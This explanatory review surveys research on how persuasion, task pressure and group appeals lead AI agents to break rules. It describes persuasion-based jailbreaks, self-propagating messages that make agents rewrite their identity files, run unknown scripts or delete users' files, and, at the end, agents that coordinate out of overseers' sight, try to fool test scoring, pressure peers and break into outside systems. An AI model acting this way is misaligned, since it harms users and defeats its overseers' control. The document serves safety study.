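Chen also tested a version with three groups of unequal wealth, in which agents could change group for free and keep what they had. No agents switched on eight models, and at most 10% did on six others. Agents on some weaker models were much more likely to switch when the richest other group invited them. Every GPT-4o mini agent and 93% of GPT-4o agents accepted, compared with at most 3% of agents on six other models, including GPT-5.4. The Claude models almost never accepted.

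None of these researchers tested whether a model would give up something that a group demanded for joining. Chen came closest, with a game in which agents could spend three of their ten points to switch teams. On 14 of the 15 models, at least 92% of agents switched after their teammates had mistreated them for five rounds. Agents could also spend a point to display their team's badge. On GPT-5.4, 98% did so in ordinary conditions, but only 48% after a teammate was caught cheating. The rules of the game set both charges, and the points were worth nothing outside it.

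## Do appeals to commitment and shared identity make models comply with requests they would refuse?

In chat experiments, appeals to commitment and shared identity make models answer some requests they would otherwise refuse. The evidence is weaker for agents that act through tools, where setting a tight deadline has led to more rule-breaking than telling them what their peers do.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorts the ways people get others to agree into seven principles. Four of them resemble parts of joining a movement: commitment (acting consistently with what one has already done), liking, social proof (doing what others do) and unity (a sense of shared identity). The other three are authority, reciprocity and scarcity.

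### Seven principles in a single chat

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested all seven of his principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. The user asked the model either to call them a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. In the authority test, for example, both prompts mentioned someone who had promised that the model would help, but in the control this person knew nothing about AI. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the prompts that used a principle.

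That version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so it is very old by late-2026 standards. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reasoned before answering. In each of 126,000 conversations, the user asked for help making one of six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

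The table gives compliance with the control prompt, followed by compliance with the principle.

| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, drug | Three newer models, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
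| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |

In the commitment test, the model first complied with a milder request. This is the foot-in-the-door technique, which usually has only a small effect on people. It may work better on models because the earlier answer is still in the context, where it serves as an example of how to reply. The control conversation in the newer study had no earlier answer, so the test can't distinguish whether the model was trying to stay consistent or imitating its earlier answer.

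Appeals to unity, or shared identity, produced the second-largest increase in compliance on the newer models. But in the published example, the person asking was a family member, so the result may not apply to an appeal from another agent in the same group.

Social proof raised compliance by 19 points on the newer models. Part of this increase may come from a reasonable inference, since a request that many people make is more likely to be legitimate.

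Of the appeals tested, liking is the closest to an emotional bond, and it had one of the smallest effects. The newer models sometimes detected the flattery, and one wrote in its reasoning, "The user is trying to butter me up". But praise in one message is very different from a friendship, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of months of friendly contact.

The ranking of the principles by effect is unreliable. In the first study, GPT-4o mini answered the same drug question 0.7% of the time with one control prompt and 99.9% of the time with another, so incidental wording mattered more than most of the principles. Running a prompt a thousand times gives a precise measure of that prompt's effect, but another prompt based on the same principle could do much better or worse. When the researchers added three insults and two drugs to the first study, the average gain fell from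 39 points to 28.

The second study also used only substances that the models sometimes, but not always, refused to discuss. We therefore can't infer from its 16-point gain how persuasion would affect requests that models always refuse.

### Asking for less after a refusal

More capable models from 2026 responded in opposite ways to a related technique called door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

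*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine models in August 2026. Each of the 60 questions asked which institution of a given kind the model thought most deserved a particular criticism. The larger request was to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
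|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Three other Claude models also complied more often after refusing, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. A technique for persuading people can evidently work on one model and backfire on another, even when the same company made both.

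Answering a harmless factual question first made all nine models less likely to comply with an objectionable request, by about 18 points on average. In the commitment tests, by contrast, the first request was a milder version of the objectionable one, and that similarity may be why the technique worked.

Jordan also tried the technique on requests that models had refused in public safety benchmarks, and no model became significantly more likely to comply. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions required only a judgement. An invitation to run a script is a request for action, so the benchmark result is probably better evidence of how agents would react.

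### From replies to actions

An agent can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models simulated office tools and clearly unethical requests, such as hiding female job applicants from a recruiter. The models made 16,822 tool calls with real content, and 8.57% of these calls were harmful actions accompanied by a refusal or an ethical objection. That figure is rough, because a human check of a small sample confirmed only two-thirds of the cases that the automated judge had put in this category. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such calls.

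The researchers also added one sentence of social pressure to each request. With neutral instructions, the models took harmful actions 12.27% of the time without pressure and 15.02% when the user mentioned earlier cooperation. An appeal to what peers do lowered the rate to 10.68%. The operator's instructions had a much larger effect. Telling the models to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests cut the overall rate from 13.64% to 2.76%.

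The appeal to earlier cooperation had a much smaller effect here than commitment had in the chats. The models and requests were different, but the user also only claimed that the model had cooperated before, whereas in the chats it had actually answered an earlier request.

An agent with memory could build up a real record of this kind. If its files list ten favours it has done for a group, every new session starts with ten examples of compliance. The files might also record its doubts or a warning from its operator, which could make it less likely to comply. Bonás and colleagues tested single sessions without lasting memory, so we can't tell from their results which effect would be stronger.

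### Pressure from the task

Agents also break rules when no group is involved. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents 1,000 tasks in travel planning, web browsing, software tools and medicine, each with explicit rules. They defined pressure as shortages of time or money, obstacles such as failing tools, and urgency or emotion from the user. They made the goal conflict with the rules, and in some cases the only correct response was to refuse.

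In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The agent explained that no permitted route existed when the request contained no urgent language, but decided to book a flight "as an exception" when the request stressed urgency.

Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while its success at reaching the goal rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following fell from 69% to 47%, and its success rate fell too. Jiang and Tang also had GPT-4o score each agent's reasoning from 0 to 5 for how strongly it argued for breaking a rule. GPT-4o's reasoning scored 4.6 and Gemini's 4.4, compared with 1.6 for the small model Qwen3-8B. When GPT-4o had to criticise its own plan first, its score rose to 4.8 and it followed slightly fewer rules.

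Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline in safety. Their results are good evidence that capable models write elaborate justifications, but weaker evidence that they break rules because of them. Llama 3 70B scored 3.5 for its justifications, yet its rule-following fell by only 3 points. GPT-4o and Gemini also followed more rules under high pressure than any of the smaller models. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

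*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) directly compared task pressure with social pressure. Twelve models worked as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation on suppliers' environmental certification. Certified suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the cheapest supplier. When the regulation carried only a small, unlikely fine and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. Claims that other people ignored the rule, or got away with ignoring it, reduced compliance less.

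This comparison is slightly biased against social pressure. The certified suppliers needed at least a week to deliver, while the others took two or three days, so an urgent deadline also gave models a practical reason to break the rule. Some models chose certified suppliers so rarely to begin with that the rate could not fall much. Grok 4.1 Fast did so only 8% of the time before anyone mentioned a deadline.

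News about peers could also make agents behave better. After reading that another company had received a fine, Grok followed the rule 92% of the time. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced rule-following in only two of the twelve models.

Any test of group influence therefore has to give the stranger's request the same deadline as the group's.

### Orders to keep going

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest level. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) simulated the experiment with an early language model. It also tried a new scenario, in case the model had learned about the original experiment from its training data.

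*Open Source LLMs Administer Maximum Electric Shocks* (2026) tested 11 more recent open-weight models. Each model had to press one of 12 buttons. If it refused, a scripted experimenter insisted up to five times. The models pressed the last button in about 30% of 2,640 runs, while 65% of Milgram's participants gave the maximum shock. Kimi-K2.5 never pressed it and MiniMax-M2.5 did so once, while Gemma-3n and LFM2-24B pressed it in nearly every run. Some models expressed distress but continued, as some of Milgram's participants had, though the researchers have not counted how often.

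The models pressed the last button in an average of 10.7 of 30 runs when the software deleted their comments from the conversation and kept only the record of which buttons they had pressed, compared with 7.5 when the comments remained. The researchers did no significance tests, so this difference needs confirming. The difference could matter for agents whose memory files record what they did but omit their reservations.

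Sometimes the software seems to have turned a refusal into compliance. The two gpt-oss models often replied in the wrong format, apparently when they were refusing. The software discarded those replies and prompted the model again, and on the next attempt the model might press the button. An operator who saw only the final action would not know that the model had tried to refuse.

### Human influence or learned patterns?

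These results have two common explanations. Models may respond to social influence as people do, or they may continue patterns of compliance found in human text. The two overlap, because a model could acquire humanlike responses by learning those patterns. Meincke and colleagues think models learned deference to experts and leniency towards group members from text, and that training on human feedback then rewarded cooperative replies.

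The explanations still make different predictions. If models respond as people do, a technique should work on most of them, under roughly the conditions where it works on people. Jordan's results count against this, and also against the simplest version of the other explanation, in which a model just continues the conversation so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed one refusal with another, as that version predicts, but Opus 5 became more willing to comply. Differences in how companies train their models to refuse may explain this better than human text does.

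Models may also conform because they are reenacting experiments described in their training data. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B a version of Asch's line-comparison task. The model never followed the majority's wrong answer when the prompt described the task as a group task. When the prompt described it as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the majority 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description, so mentioning Asch doesn't have this effect on every model.

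Bose also tested the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because of what they have already put into it. The effect is about 35 percentage points in people, but gpt-oss-120B showed essentially none, even when the prompt named the effect. If other models behave similarly, having already made sacrifices for a group might not keep an agent in it. However, the prompt made quitting easy by stating plainly that continuing had poor prospects, which a group trying to keep its members would be unlikely to admit.

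The idea that models repeat patterns learned from human text fits more of this evidence than the idea that they have a general humanlike response to influence. But it is hard to disprove, because human text contains examples of almost every reaction, including refusal. Research on people can suggest which appeals to test, but the tests have to be run on the model the operator uses.

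## Will an agent run code or rewrite its instructions because another agent invites it?

Some agents will do both. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no chain of converts in real Moltbook posts, but they also ran controlled experiments in which one agent tried to win over others through ordinary messages. Some agents rewrote their identity files, ran an install script from an unknown source or deleted a user's files at another agent's suggestion. Others refused, and the outcome depended largely on the model and the agent's other tasks. These experiments are the closest laboratory test of what the Church of Molt attempted, but they did not compare responses to the same action offered with and without group membership.

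### Six agents on one project

In the first setting, six agents shared a software project with a common task queue, a single sandbox and private messaging. Five of them had ordinary instructions. The sixth agent's instructions gave it an ideology to spread, and it could only send messages.

The researchers tested two ideologies they considered benign, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. They also tested two they considered harmful, the supremacy of one country (China, Germany or the United States) and the supremacy of AI over people.

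It is hard to guess which wording will spread, so the researchers searched for effective instructions for the sixth agent. They started with several versions, ran each one four times, and scored it by how far the other agents took up the ideology. Kimi K2.5, an open model, then rewrote the versions based on the scores, and the cycle usually ran for nine generations. The researchers developed the harmful ideologies only on Gemini 3 Flash, because every attempt on Claude Haiku 4.5 failed. The results therefore describe the best messages from a long search, and an ordinary invitation would probably be less effective.

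At the end of a run, the software sent the five other agents a warning that it was about to clear their context and gave them a last turn to write in their memory files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that just retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a conservation plan.

This standard was easier to meet for AI welfare. An agent could score 3 by proposing a specific protection for AI systems, and the bred message asked agents to name a right that AI systems should have. An agent that answered the question and noted its answer could therefore be counted as a convert. The GPT-5.4 memory file that the researchers reproduce looks much like this, with a summary of an argument followed by one suggested right. The agents' ordinary instructions also told them to record their teammates'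 ideas, so the figures for AI welfare may overstate how many agents took up the cause.

### What the converts did

Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that took up the whale cause began writing software to interpret whale clicks. They also planned to contact marine researchers but had no email access. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash that took up AI supremacy stopped their assigned tasks, wrote manifestos, and edited a start-up file so the slogans would reappear. In one run out of twenty, an agent also sent requests to the cloud provider's internal configuration service.

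Even the whales would be a problem for an operator, because the agents were supposed to be building something else. The label "benign" describes the idea and gives little indication of the effects of adopting it.

The Gemini agents that adopted harmful ideologies often discussed converting or "purging" those that had not, including in conversations between agents that had started the run with ordinary instructions. One agent announced that the network was "83% pure", meaning five of the six agents, and proposed isolating the last one. This resembles hostility to an out-group, but the bred instructions had told the first agent to treat continued work on assigned tasks as disloyalty, so later converts may have been elaborating on that instruction.

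In a second arrangement, the first agent could message only one teammate, which could message the rest. Adoption was much lower because the ideology usually didn't spread from that teammate to the others. Much of the spread in the original arrangement therefore came from one persistent agent messaging everyone, as it did on Moltbook.

### Pairs of agents that forget each other

The second setting imitates the open internet, where agents may meet once and then lose all record of the conversation, unlike teammates, who can keep reminding each other of an idea. Each agent had its own sandbox with an empty memory file and a SOUL.md containing OpenClaw's default text. Two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then cleared the conversation, and any agent that had adopted the message met a new partner, keeping only its files.

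The researchers put the message in the first agent's SOUL.md. At each hop, a judge model decided whether the new partner's files now contained the message and directions likely to make the partner pass it on. The share of partners that met this standard is an estimate of p, the chance that one meeting produces a new adopter. An adopter that meets m new agents produces m × p new adopters on average, so the message multiplies if m is greater than 1/p. If p is 0.5, each adopter has to meet more than two new agents for the message to multiply.

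Most ideologies from the team setting spread poorly in the paired setting. AI supremacy and German supremacy did not reach even the first partner, and those that spread further lost much of their content. The researchers then evolved new versions in the paired setting, and some of these kept their ideology over ten hops.

Other messages kept spreading after the ideology had faded. One began as an invitation for agents to write down their stance on AI rights and pass the invitation on. Several hops later, the position on rights had disappeared, but agents still treated the next agent as part of a "chain of minds" and asked it to do the same. In another chain, praise for American technology turned into a note about depending on Linux and a common type of processor.

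The experiment's design favoured agents that kept recruiting but lost the doctrine, so comparing them with religious recruits who take part in the rituals without accepting the teachings could mislead. Only agents whose files would make them pass something on went through to the next hop, so the recruiting instruction had to survive in every chain that continued, while the doctrine could gradually be lost.

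The best-preserved messages included a request to copy them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole SOUL.md with such a message. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more reluctant and usually kept the ideological messages in separate files.

### Running a script and deleting files

Four other messages asked agents to do something specific. One asked them to create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, another to alter the user's version-control software so that it silently added a comment to code files, and a third to delete files from the user's home directory. The fourth, which is the closest to the church's request, asked them to download and run an install script from an unknown source.

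Papadopoulos and colleagues bred versions of all four that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Adoption fell a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant.

More agents adopted the message than ran the install script exactly as instructed, because some inspected the script first. In this experiment, the script installed a harmless tool for fetching web pages, so an agent that read it and then ran it behaved quite sensibly. The instruction the agent saved is more dangerous, because an agent that downloads the script again in a later session will run whatever the script's author has since put there.

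In one run, the deletion message led an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 to list the user's research notes, personal budget and access keys, ask its partner for the full instructions, and delete the files. The agent then deleted the remaining credentials and added the instructions to its SOUL.md, whose default text tells agents to treat their access to someone's life with respect. The message falsely described whose files these were, which made deleting them look like a chore. It didn't offer the agent friendship or a place in a group.

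This case complicates the general finding that harmful content spreads less than benign content. Claude Haiku 4.5 never took up a harmful ideology in either setting. The researchers also failed to evolve a message that made it send out secrets, although they had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did delete a user's work when the message disguised the harm. A request's apparent harm to the model probably matters more than its actual harm.

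Failing to breed a message that works on a model is also only weak evidence that the model is safe. The researchers' usual method never found a deletion message that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they found one only after switching to a coding agent that read the transcripts and revised the text.

### Why the identity file matters

Agents that adopted an action message usually saved it in SOUL.md, but some saved it only in other files. The table shows what happened when they met their next partner.

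| | Saved in SOUL.md | Saved only in other files |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adopters | 88% | 12% |
| Next partner adopted the message | 55% | 17% |
| Adopter failed to pass it on | 23% | 68% |
| Partner failed to take it up | 22% | 14% |

Most of the difference comes from adopters that never raised the subject. When an adopter did raise it, the partner took it up about 71% of the time (55 of 77) in the first group and 55% (17 of 31) in the second. An agent starts with SOUL.md already in its instructions, but it has to open other files itself and may dismiss what it finds there.

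But the agents chose where to save the message, so those that used other files may have been less willing to spread it from the start. The researchers could have checked this by moving the text from one file to another before the next session.

Across both groups, about half of the meetings produced a new adopter. At that rate, a message would spread if each adopter met more than two new agents as easy to persuade as those in the experiment.

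### Which models refused

The table below summarises the results for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

| Model | AI supremacy in the team | AI welfare in the team | Action messages in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No spread | Spread | No spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No spread | Spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | No spread | Spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |
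| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | Very little spread |

AI supremacy also spread on two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B. In the team setting, AI welfare spread on every model except DeepSeek, whose agents did not write it to memory, apparently because they lacked the skill.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the action messages throughout. Even when the researchers put a message in the agent's SOUL.md, the agent removed it and warned its partner. Breeding new messages against this model also failed, even when the messages asked for harmless actions or the identity file was empty. Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro both objected to self-copying instructions as such. Papadopoulos and colleagues did this work at Anthropic, which makes Sonnet, but they also report that Anthropic's smaller Haiku model did badly.

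GPT-5.4's result is more worrying than it looks in the table. The researchers had bred the action messages on Claude Haiku 4.5, yet GPT-5.4 accepted them about as often as Haiku did. Messages bred on GPT-5.4 itself might have spread further. GPT-5.4 had also rejected AI supremacy in the team, so a model can reject an openly harmful ideology and still accept a harmful action with an innocent-sounding reason.

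OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests. These newer models may resist better, but GPT-5.4 was a strong model for its time, so an operator can't infer resistance from general ability.

### Idle agents and empty identity files

Papadopoulos and colleagues also varied the agents' circumstances while keeping the action messages the same. Agents were most susceptible when they had nothing to do and their identity file, SOUL.md, contained only a statement that their soul was not yet defined. With this kind of identity file, even Gemini 3.1 Pro began to accept some messages.

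The basic setting already made agents fairly easy to recruit. When they were woken, they were told to continue their task or find one, and that they could message another agent. Their workspace was almost empty, so talking to that agent was the obvious thing to do, and the other agent had a project to offer. An agent with a full inbox and a deadline might never have started the conversation.

Giving agents coding tasks reduced the spread of the message, but mainly by distracting agents that had already adopted it. At the start of the next session, they found project files from the previous one and went back to work without mentioning the message to their new partner. This helps other operators more than the operator whose agent adopted the message, because the instructions are still in that agent's identity file.

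A well-defined personality didn't protect agents. One agent playing a pirate kept to pirate dialect as it installed the tool, saved the instructions in its SOUL.md and promised to pass them on.

In the social-media version, the opening notice told the agent that it had signed up for an "agent network" and should use the session to talk to other agents. Adoption fell substantially. One agent pointed out that it couldn't verify who its partner was. It was willing to look into the install command separately but wouldn't put a stranger's text in its SOUL.md.

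This notice was the only variation that told agents they belonged to a group, and it made them more suspicious. But a network that anyone can join is a weak kind of group, and the notice also implied that the partner was a stranger. An explicit warning about self-spreading ideas worked better, stopping the action messages completely.

### A local copy of Moltbook

In the paired setting, the other agent's message is guaranteed attention, but a forum post rarely gets any. To test the message on a forum, the researchers built Clawstagram, a private copy of Moltbook, and six agents filled it with posts and comments. A new agent then browsed the site with the bred message as the latest post. If the agent saved the message in its files, the software cleared its context and moved the site's clock forward two hours. The agent then had to write a post that could win over the next newcomer.

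Some posts persuaded the first reader, but that reader's own post never persuaded anyone else, even though the researchers tried both breeding methods and gave some agents empty identity files.

One of these failures is especially relevant to the church. The researchers bred a harmless message that described a "Welcome Ritual" for newcomers. Agents were to create a small file saying that they were part of the network, describe themselves in SOUL.md as welcomers, and welcome the next arrival in the same way. This membership ritual requires little of an agent apart from the change to its identity file. An agent that accepted it came back and posted a long meditation on arriving as a process. The post mentioned the ritual, but the instructions were buried in philosophy, and the next agent didn't follow them.

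The site's other posts probably contributed to this. They were full of talk about digital souls and the nature of consciousness, and the new agent began to write about similar subjects. The site was also small, and an agent that saw the same few names each time it ran had little reason to repeat an announcement to them. On the real Moltbook, a message would compete with far more posts but also reach far more agents.

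In the partial exception, the researchers changed the install script so that running it overwrote the agent's SOUL.md and memory. The agent only had to run the script once and didn't have to copy anything accurately. A post then won over the next agent about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4, and never on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested only one hop, but each new adopter would start with an identical SOUL.md, so copying errors should weaken the message less. The Church of Molt's joining script had the same advantage.

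### Covenant, awakening and continuity

Many of the bred messages sound religious. They invite agents to join a covenant, awaken to their true nature, or carry a memory across the death of the conversation. Papadopoulos and colleagues identified six recurring themes, including resonance and echoes, formal "protocols", and consciousness or continuity. The last appeared in 99% of the successful messages.

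Such language may persuade agents, or the model that wrote the messages may tend to produce it. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5 for new messages and counted the themes before any breeding. Consciousness or continuity already appeared in 96% of them, so breeding can't have made those themes much more common. A coming "convergence" appeared in half of the unbred messages but only 14% of the bred ones. Several other models produced similar themes when asked to write such messages, although Llama 3.3 mostly did not.

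The experiment's setup may have prompted some of this. When the researchers removed mentions of context wipes and SOUL.md from their request to Kimi, the share of messages about consciousness or continuity fell to 53%. Agents in these tests did lose their conversations and keep their files, so even a practical writer had a reason to mention continuity.

Removing the themes is a better test of their effect. In the team setting, the researchers compared the original messages with versions stripped of the themes and versions rewritten around two of them. Both changes reduced adoption on Gemini 3 Flash, and stripping the themes usually reduced it more, especially for the harmful ideologies. Some of the loss therefore came from altering carefully evolved text, but the themes seem to have helped too.

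Results in the paired setting were similar but less consistent. Harmful ideologies usually spread less well without the themes, but the American one spread better. When the researchers bred messages from scratch and told Kimi to avoid the themes, some still spread well, mostly the benign ones, so the themes are evidently not necessary for a message to spread. The rewritten messages kept traces of the themes, and the results varied a lot between runs.

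Removing the themes made little difference overall to how well the action messages spread, but on Gemini 3 Flash the spread of the cryptocurrency message fell sharply. That message had the most elaborate language of the four, presenting a pointless text file as a tradition that each agent could choose to continue. In one conversation, the recruited agent said it was interested in agents building something like a culture across context resets, and "not because of the crypto angle". This is the closest the experiments come to showing that agents respond to the appeal of belonging. But the cryptocurrency message's spread didn't fall on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the install-script message spread much better without the themes.

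Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest two ways the mystical language might help. It could make a harmful idea look more acceptable, which would explain why it mattered most for harmful messages. It could also make an agent that has already adopted the message more likely to pass it on. To test the second possibility, they compared two models' internal activity under mystical and plain messages and extracted the difference as a direction. Pushing the models along this direction made them contact other agents more often. However, the mystical messages may also have urged spreading more strongly, in which case the direction would reflect that urging and not the mystical tone.

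Agents also changed the messages. In chains of twenty hops, some added the names of earlier carriers or an endorsement from a particular agent, and others turned orders into suggestions. In a follow-up test, some of these later versions of the cryptocurrency and install-script messages spread better than the originals. We can't tell which change helped because these versions differed from the originals in several ways, though a list of earlier members might make a group more attractive.

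### The same request without a group

Agents also run harmful code when nobody invites them to join anything. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents with messages in neutral, work-like language. Across 2,250 trials on five models, 63% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 82% when one agent recommended a skill that contained the harmful instructions, and the attack spread for up to five hops. These rates aren't comparable with those from the paired experiments because the procedures differed, but they show that attacks can succeed without language about covenants or awakenings.

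Who makes the request may matter more. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models the same harmful command. Seventeen ran it when asked directly, 15 when it came from a planted document, and all 18 when another agent asked. Some models therefore refused the command from one source and obeyed it from another. But only one more model obeyed a fellow agent than obeyed a direct request, and the requesting agent was passing on work within a shared system rather than inviting the model to join a group.

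Neither comparison isolates the effect of joining a group. In the paired experiments, the cryptocurrency message framed its request as a tradition and the deletion message framed its request as a chore, but the requested actions and the reasons given also differed. Removing the themes changed a message's tone but did not necessarily remove the invitation to take part. The Welcome Ritual would be a convenient starting point for a cleaner test in the paired setting. Researchers could ask all the agents for the same small file and the same kind of addition to SOUL.md, but describe these to half of them as the way newcomers join and to the other half as a routine set-up step.

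## What did OpenAI's agents do for a group they had formed themselves?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test found one another on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They divided up work, gave one another orders, and sometimes agreed to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn something. About 700 of them also helped break into outside systems, chiefly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the group worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

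Unlike the Church of Molt, this group had no doctrine and no joining script. An agent took part by posting.

### How the group formed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data by using a particular flaw in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the data. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

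All the agents downloaded software from the same internal server, and some noticed traces of other agents there. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message on the server asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many reacted with excitement, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

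Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched found the board, and most of those were stuck and kept trying. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. The behaviour on the board is therefore weak evidence of how a typical agent in the test would have treated a group.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. An agent that had already seen its answer called itself "poisoned", because it expected to fail whatever it did next. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Instead they spent days trying, as a group, to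 find out how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

The attack on Hugging Face began as a sideline to this project. On 11 July, one agent reported a breakthrough, and the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The second figure refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses the same four-hour definition.

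In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that most of the attackers seemed to be newcomers who joined an attack already under way. But most of the 700 attackers, about 480 (90% of 533), had been on the board for at least a few hours. Many of these agents had started on 10 or 11 July, which may be what she meant by new.

### Names, owners and vetoes

Agents named themselves, often after their tasks. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent introduced itself as PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace a detail that OpenAI removed.) The new agent had the same task and could do much more work before it had to stop. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that it could take over the research.

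PHASEONE[big] became a manager. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that traced back to it.

The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They wrote HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO to block a plan, and an "owner" decided who could change a shared file. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but wasn't supposed to replace the file on its own. The teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules worked less well when another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead.

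After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

Cotra said the investigators at first wondered whether the holds and vetoes were "some sort of weird play-acting". They changed their minds after they followed individual projects from one agent to the next and saw that the assignments affected what agents did.

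### Risking a task for the others

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of any agent that tried them. On 9 July, agents were trying to find out whether they could make their computing environment restart. One agent asked another, 53927, to test a method that might permanently crash the agent using it. Agent 53927, which had a small budget left, agreed and promised to report back, but it never did, and its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, its peers grew worried, concluded that the loss was permanent, and told everyone not to repeat the test.

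Another agent, 49903, thought of a way to send information about the scoring to the board after an agent had submitted its answer. The agent running the experiment would have stopped by then, so only the others could benefit, and a malfunction could make that agent fail. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway, and one described this in its reasoning as altruistic. Agent 49903 prepared a more ambitious version but cancelled it minutes before submitting. It estimated the risk to its own result at more than 10% and thought the others already had enough evidence.

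PHASEONE[big] later revived these experiments and appointed recruiters to find volunteers. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had the least to lose, and sometimes pressured them heavily.

One project needed volunteers to shut down the program they were supposed to be working on, in the hope that an easier version would replace it. If no easier version appeared, a volunteer could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. An agent in charge told one volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer believed it was poisoned and decided to run the experiment.

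An agent called KAM1196A was less willing. It first promised to take part, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Then it asked to wait another two hours. ARVO36861B, the agent pressing it, replied "please honor commit" and argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so would lose nothing, while the information would save "hundreds".

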